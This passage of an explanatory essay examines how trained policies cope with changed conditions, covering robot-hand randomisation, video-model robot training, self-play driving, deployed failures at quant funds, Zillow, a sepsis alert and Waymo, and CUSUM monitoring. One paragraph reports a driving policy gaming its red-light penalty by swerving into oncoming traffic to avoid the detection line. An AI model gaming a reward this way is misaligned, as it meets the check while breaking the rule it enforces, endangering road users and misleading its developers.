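4. If the average result is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Meanwhile, the policy trains on simulated hands whose parameters are drawn from the current ranges. In simulation, training this way was much faster than training from scratch with fixed ranges, which took longer the wider the ranges were.

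The researchers tested the method on a real robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or succeeded 50 times in a row. The table shows the number of successes, from 500 simulated trials and ten real ones per policy. The range widths are relative to the narrowest in the table, and are calculated from the researchers' figures for the average logarithm of the widths.

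| How the ranges were set | Typical width | Simulation, mean | Real hand, mean | Real hand, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | At most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatically, early in training | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatically, midway | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatically, late | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatically, extended training (XL) | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatically, extended training (XXL) | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

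The fairest comparison is between the policies trained on the hand-set ranges and the late automatic ones, because they had the same network and training time. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation, but the automatic one had about five times as many successes on the real hand. The exploitation theorem describes this kind of reversed pair. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, so it was a within-regime test for the hand-set policy, whose high score was little evidence of how well it would do on the real hand.

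The other rows do not isolate the effect of width, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Every policy trained with at least some randomisation, but the researchers did compare training with and without it for the network that tracked the Rubik's cube through cameras. Without randomisation, the network's average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, it was 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in reality.

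The researchers unintentionally tested a regime change when they reran an older policy on their current robot hand. It had averaged 18.8 successes in an earlier study but now averaged only 4.0. They think changes to the equipment since then caused the drop. They also think the new policy with manually set ranges failed because they had not retuned those ranges for the altered hardware. Ranges that people adjust until a policy works on one machine may suit only that machine in its condition at the time.

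The Rubik's cube was harder. The hand had to perform a fixed sequence of 43 face turns and flips, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube. The best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, and when the policy had to rely on cameras alone, it never completed the sequence.

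### Gloves, blankets and a toy giraffe

The researchers also disturbed the real hand in ways absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition. These were regime-shift tests on a physical machine, but the researchers did not count successes and failures, so the tests don't show how much each disturbance reduced performance.

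The researchers measured adaptation more carefully in simulation, over 10,000 trials. In trials that reached 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips eventually took about 4 seconds. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adjusted, but it never quite did as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that the policy's memory may have retained information about the intact hand.

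Memory is useful here because the physics stays fixed between disturbances. Once the policy has adapted to the glove, the same adaptation works on the next turn because the glove is just as slippery. A trader who works out how other funds behave can't rely on this, because those funds may change their behavior once the trader acts on that knowledge, as the Lucas critique warns.

### World-Gymnast

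In a conventional simulator, somebody has to model every new object and scene. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *World-Gymnast* by training a robot arm inside a video model learned from recordings of real robots. Given only a starting photograph and the arm's movements, the model generates a video of what happens next.

The starting policy was a version of OpenVLA trained to imitate real demonstrations. It made eight attempts at each task inside the video model. GPT-4o labeled each attempt a success or a failure based on the generated frames, and GRPO updated the policy using these labels.

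For comparison, they trained the same starting policy by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator designed to copy this robot's setup. They trained another policy to imitate successful attempts from the video model, mixed with real demonstrations. The table shows success rates on a real arm, in percent, with standard errors. Each policy had 50 trials per task, in five rounds of ten.

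| Task | Starting policy | Imitating generated successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

Average success rose from 29% to 68% with practice in the video model and to 45% with practice in SIMPLER. The 18-fold improvement that Sharma and colleagues highlight is for the sink task, where the starting policy succeeded only about twice in 50 trials. The lead over SIMPLER on three of the four tasks is too large to put down to chance. Imitating generated successes hardly helped, so the benefit came from trial and error in the video model, not simply from more generated examples.

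The comparison favoured SIMPLER in one respect, because its policy practised on digital copies of all four test tasks, while the policy trained in the video model practised on different tasks. But the video model offered more variety, with 17 tasks compared with seven. The rewards also differed, because the starting policy finished most of the SIMPLER tasks so rarely that the researchers had to give partial credit there. As with *RoboScape-R*, the results do not separate the effect of the learned model's quality from the effect of more varied practice.

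This transfer test used four tasks that an automated testing station happened to support. The arm and the kinds of scene were familiar from the recordings, and the researchers did not change the conditions between training and testing. When they trained the policy further, starting from a photograph of the test scene, its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at other tasks.

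### Depicting a rare event and surviving one

The researchers have not tested some of World-Gymnast's claimed advantages on a physical robot. They used an image generator to add distracting objects to the starting photographs, and success on the standard tasks rose from 74% to 78%. They measured this inside the video model, so it is not evidence that the real arm works better in a cluttered kitchen. They also warn that policies may exploit errors in the model's physics.

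Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should do most of their training and testing in world models and use the real world sparingly. Yang is also the senior researcher on World-Gymnast. The proposal is especially attractive for rare events on the road, which developers cannot safely rehearse. But these events also appear least often in recordings, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not work from starting images far from its training data.

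A driving world model might generate a convincing video of a moose stepping onto a motorway, but the video shows only what the generator can depict. The moose may not move like a real one, the car may not brake realistically, and practice with such videos may not prevent collisions. To measure the benefit, a developer would have to compare how policies trained with and without the generated moose respond to real ones. If a car meets a moose once in a million kilometres, ten million kilometres of driving with each policy would produce only about ten encounters, so avoiding nine collisions instead of seven could easily be luck. The developer could stage more encounters on a test track with a dummy, but the dummy would move only in ways somebody had planned.

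### Driving policies that learn from copies of themselves

A driving policy can also learn without recordings, through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulator. The traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They in effect applied domain randomisation to behaviour instead of friction, by giving each road user its own randomly chosen priorities, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Drivers could not see one another's priorities and had to cope with whatever the others did.

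The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. All three are simulators, and *CaRL* (2025) describes the result as transfer from one simulator to another. Two of the benchmarks reconstruct scenes from recorded traffic, but a rule-based program controls the other cars, so no human drivers could react to the policy. The paper's average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents also comes from simulation, with copies of the policy as the other drivers.

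Self-play may not be essential to these scores. The *CaRL* policy, which was trained without it, scored 93.1 on one of the benchmarks after a thousandth as much simulated experience as the Apple policy, which scored 93.8. Training the two policies took a similar amount of computation in total, because Apple's simulator runs faster. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with versions that also controlled up to ten others, and found no consistent advantage for self-play in six evaluations, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

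Self-play gives a policy practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a car that starts near the edge of the road. The self-play policy slows down and steers back, while a policy trained by imitation drifts off the road. This is only one example of compounding error.

### Preparing for real roads in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Apple's approach, aiming to eventually put a policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two small networks on a detailed map of the city. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Apple policy. They were a tenth the size of Apple's network, had much less experience, and had never driven on CARLA's maps, so the study was not an exact replication.

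Randomisation mattered even when policies moved from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls in more complicated ways.

One of the policies also avoided the penalty for running red lights without stopping. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the line without touching it, and drove through the red light. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

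Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies still crash too often and follow traffic rules too inconsistently for real roads. The training also assumed that a car detects every other road user perfectly, which real sensors cannot do.

A further problem is that the policies learned to drive among copies of themselves. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, although the side road had a yield line. Hiding that line from the cars changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies had evidently settled on some other way of deciding, which works when the same network controls both cars but may not work with a person on the main road, who would expect the other car to wait.

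Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe this as a general weakness of pure self-play, which can produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people. To address it, they add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training, as an incentive to drive more like a person. They report that the resulting policies coordinate with human trajectories kept out of training. But recorded drivers don't react to the policy as real ones might, by braking, hooting or learning to take advantage of a car that always gives way.

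## Deployed systems: policies in use when conditions changed

Once a policy is in use, nobody controls which conditions change, and several usually change at once. Accounts of public failures can show that a policy did badly in new conditions and roughly how much harm resulted. They cannot show how often this happens, because policies that cope with a new regime are rarely reported. They also cannot show whether synthetic training would have helped, because nobody ran a second fund or fleet with a differently trained policy on the same days.

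### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use computer models to decide which shares to buy and which to bet against. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost a great deal of money. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, one such move would have a probability below 1 in 10¹³⁰, so a wrong risk model is a better explanation than bad luck.

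Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated typical strategies on market data. In a follow-up (Khandani and Lo, 2011), they trace the losses to funds reducing their positions in July and early August. A fund that needs cash sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against. Both trades move prices against other funds with similar positions, and the resulting losses can force those funds to do the same. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money, which left fewer buyers.

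The dynamics changed, but only briefly. In the published version, a simulated strategy that made money by selling shares to hurried buyers and buying them from hurried sellers lost heavily that week, but was profitable before and after. Retraining on that week alone could therefore have taught a policy to abandon a pattern that was about to return. Prices partly reversed on 10 August, and some funds missed part of the recovery.

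Borrowing is the main competing explanation for the size of the losses. If a fund holds positions worth eight times its own capital, a 3% loss on those positions costs it 24% of that capital. A fund with no debt would lose 3% and could wait for prices to recover.

Crowded positions still cause losses. CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that systematic funds' average return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July. Funds run by human stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period, so automated policies were not alone in losing money.

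### Zillow's home buying in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business forecast what a home would sell for, made the owner an offer, renovated the home and resold it. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow wrote down its homes by about $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The company closed its home-buying business and announced that it would cut 25% of its more than 6,400 staff.

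Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which had risen rapidly during the pandemic. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company found prices too hard to forecast more than six months ahead. Even a small error in the monthly growth rate matters over six months. If a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by 0.5%, its six-month forecast for a $400,000 home will be about $25,000 too high.

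But Zillow had other problems. Two weeks before the closure, it paused new purchases and gave a different reason, a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Homes awaiting renovation also stay exposed to price changes for longer. Opendoor, a rival with a similar business, kept buying homes in the same market, so the change in prices is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

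A policy that makes offers can also overpay in a stable market. Suppose a model's estimates are $15,000 too high for half of all homes and $15,000 too low for the other half. A test on past sales would show an average error of zero. But if owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys.

### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

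The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it. Its developer, the medical-records company Epic, reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random scores would give 0.5.

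In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the alert at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the alert caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it therefore missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms. These figures do not measure deaths.

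The failure appeared when the model moved between hospitals, not when conditions at one hospital changed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external tests of the same version. Hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of when sepsis begins, or from an original estimate that was too optimistic.

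A second version did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But results varied widely between institutions, and most warnings were still false. When sepsis is rare, warnings can still be mostly false even if the AUC is good. Suppose an alert catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Its warnings are correct 47% of the time if 10% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% of the time if 2% do.

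The pandemic was a clearer regime shift for the Michigan hospital. It changed the mix of patients, and in April 2020 the hospital switched off its sepsis alert because of false warnings, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

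Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this arrangement, which had worked in smaller outages, failed in a larger one. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they requested confirmation faster than the staff could answer, and some stood still at junctions while they waited.

A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal the delays that build up when many cars request help at once. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car seldom waits long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

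Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail. Some signals were dark by noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figures imply that many cars stopped more than once.

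*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a more critical account, listing 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. The agency believes that these records miss many incidents, but acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

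The cars mostly recognised the dark signals, so the failure lay partly in staffing and in the rule for asking for help. According to Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, another cause was that some robotaxis were blocking others. This is hard to fix if the company handles each car separately instead of moving the fleet as a whole.

Of the operators in these cases, Waymo relies most openly on simulation, where its software has driven billions of miles. Waymo does not say in either of its accounts whether the simulations included hundreds of cars sharing one overloaded help desk. A simulator that modelled only the road would not have covered this situation.

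### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

In a second Waymo case, the car detected a rare hazard. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), the flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

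WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had already needed rescue from high water in the same city 16 days earlier.

Waymo recalled the driving software on 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a final remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. These limits did not stop cars from entering floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, in *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), that the streets had flooded before the official flash-flood advisory arrived. One of the newspaper's journalists spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute journey in a car that got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed.

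Waymo then suspended service in six cities. In November it also paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

Texas and Georgia have long had floods, so the cars could have met unfamiliar conditions without any change in the weather. Waymo had expanded to more cities and was providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a hazard that affects one trip in a million occurs about every two weeks. Even without a change of regime, more driving would eventually have exposed the weakness.

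It is also unclear how much of the failure came from a learned policy. In San Antonio the car detected the water, so the mistake was in its response, which engineers may have written by hand. Waymo left the description of the cause blank in its recall report.

### Banks' models during the pandemic

Surveys give a better idea of how common such problems are, because they also include operators whose systems kept working. The Bank of England surveyed UK banks in August 2020, and about a third reported that the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse.

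One likely reason is that support for borrowers weakened the usual link between losing income and missing mortgage payments, because a household on a payment holiday had no payments due. The survey's figure is a share of banks, not of models, so a bank where one model out of fifty performed poorly counts the same as one where most models failed. The banks also assessed their own models, and many of those models made predictions for people to use rather than making decisions.

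### Watching inputs, decisions and outcomes

An operator can look for a shift in the data that goes into a policy, in what the policy does, or in the results.

Input data is available immediately. Waymo follows forecasts, official alerts and live weather so that it can restrict service before a storm. But the operator has to choose what to watch, and the Atlanta flood arrived before the official advisory. A burst water main would flood a street without any weather warning. Input monitors also cannot detect shifts that leave the mix of inputs unchanged, like the fall in p in the trading example, and they can raise alarms over harmless changes, as when more of the bakery's customers start to pay by card.

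Changes in a policy's decisions can reveal a problem before anyone knows the results. After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark signals. A hospital can also count warnings per day. A company that buys homes could track how many owners accept its offers, since a sudden rise may mean the offers are too high.

Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they may come late. A company that buys 9,680 homes a quarter and resells each one three months later will have bought another 9,680 before the first results come in. Outcomes can also depend on the policy. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection in time, the patient never develops sepsis, and the correct warning looks like a false one.

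### A cumulative-sum alarm

Even when outcomes arrive quickly, the operator has to distinguish a change of regime from a run of bad luck. Looking at total profit is a slow way to do this. A trader who earned 50 units in the last year at p = 0.6 would take about 250 days to lose them at p = 0.4.

The *cumulative-sum* method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, doesn't let past success hide recent losses. In general, each new result adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result is under the new regime than under the old one. The score never falls below zero. For the trading example, where a win and a loss carry equal weight, this reduces to a simple count:

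- After a losing day, add 1 to the score.
- After a winning day, subtract 1, unless the score is already zero.
- Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

While p is 0.6, the score tends to fall back to zero. Once p drops to 0.4, it tends to rise by 0.2 a day. Starting from zero, the average time to an alarm is

15(1.5ʰ − 1) − 5h days in the old regime

5h − 10(1 − (2/3)ʰ) days in the new one

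The first number should be large, because every alarm in the old regime is false. The second is the delay in detecting a real change, during which the policy loses 0.2 units a day.

| Threshold h | Average days to a false alarm | Average delay after the change | Expected loss during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 16 days | 3.3 units |
| 10 | 800 | 40 days | 8.0 units |
| 15 | 6,478 | 65 days | 13.0 units |

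Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 makes false alarms about eight times rarer but adds 25 days of losses after a real change.

To choose between them, the trader needs to know what a false alarm costs and how often the regime changes. Suppose the trader stops trading for 25 days to investigate each false alarm, giving up 5 units of expected profit. If the regime changes about once a year, false alarms and delay together cost roughly 16 units per change with a threshold of 5, 10 units with a threshold of 10, and 13 units with a threshold of 15. If it changes about once in ten years, the same thresholds cost roughly 130, 23 and 15 units per change. The best threshold is therefore 10 in the first case and 15 in the second, but the trader cannot estimate how often changes will come using a record from a single regime.

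Smaller changes take longer to detect. If p falls only to 0.5, the policy breaks even, and an alarm with a threshold of 10 takes 110 days on average to go off. An alarm also cannot show how long the new regime will last. A fund that stopped trading in response to its losses on 9 August 2007 would have missed the next day's rebound.
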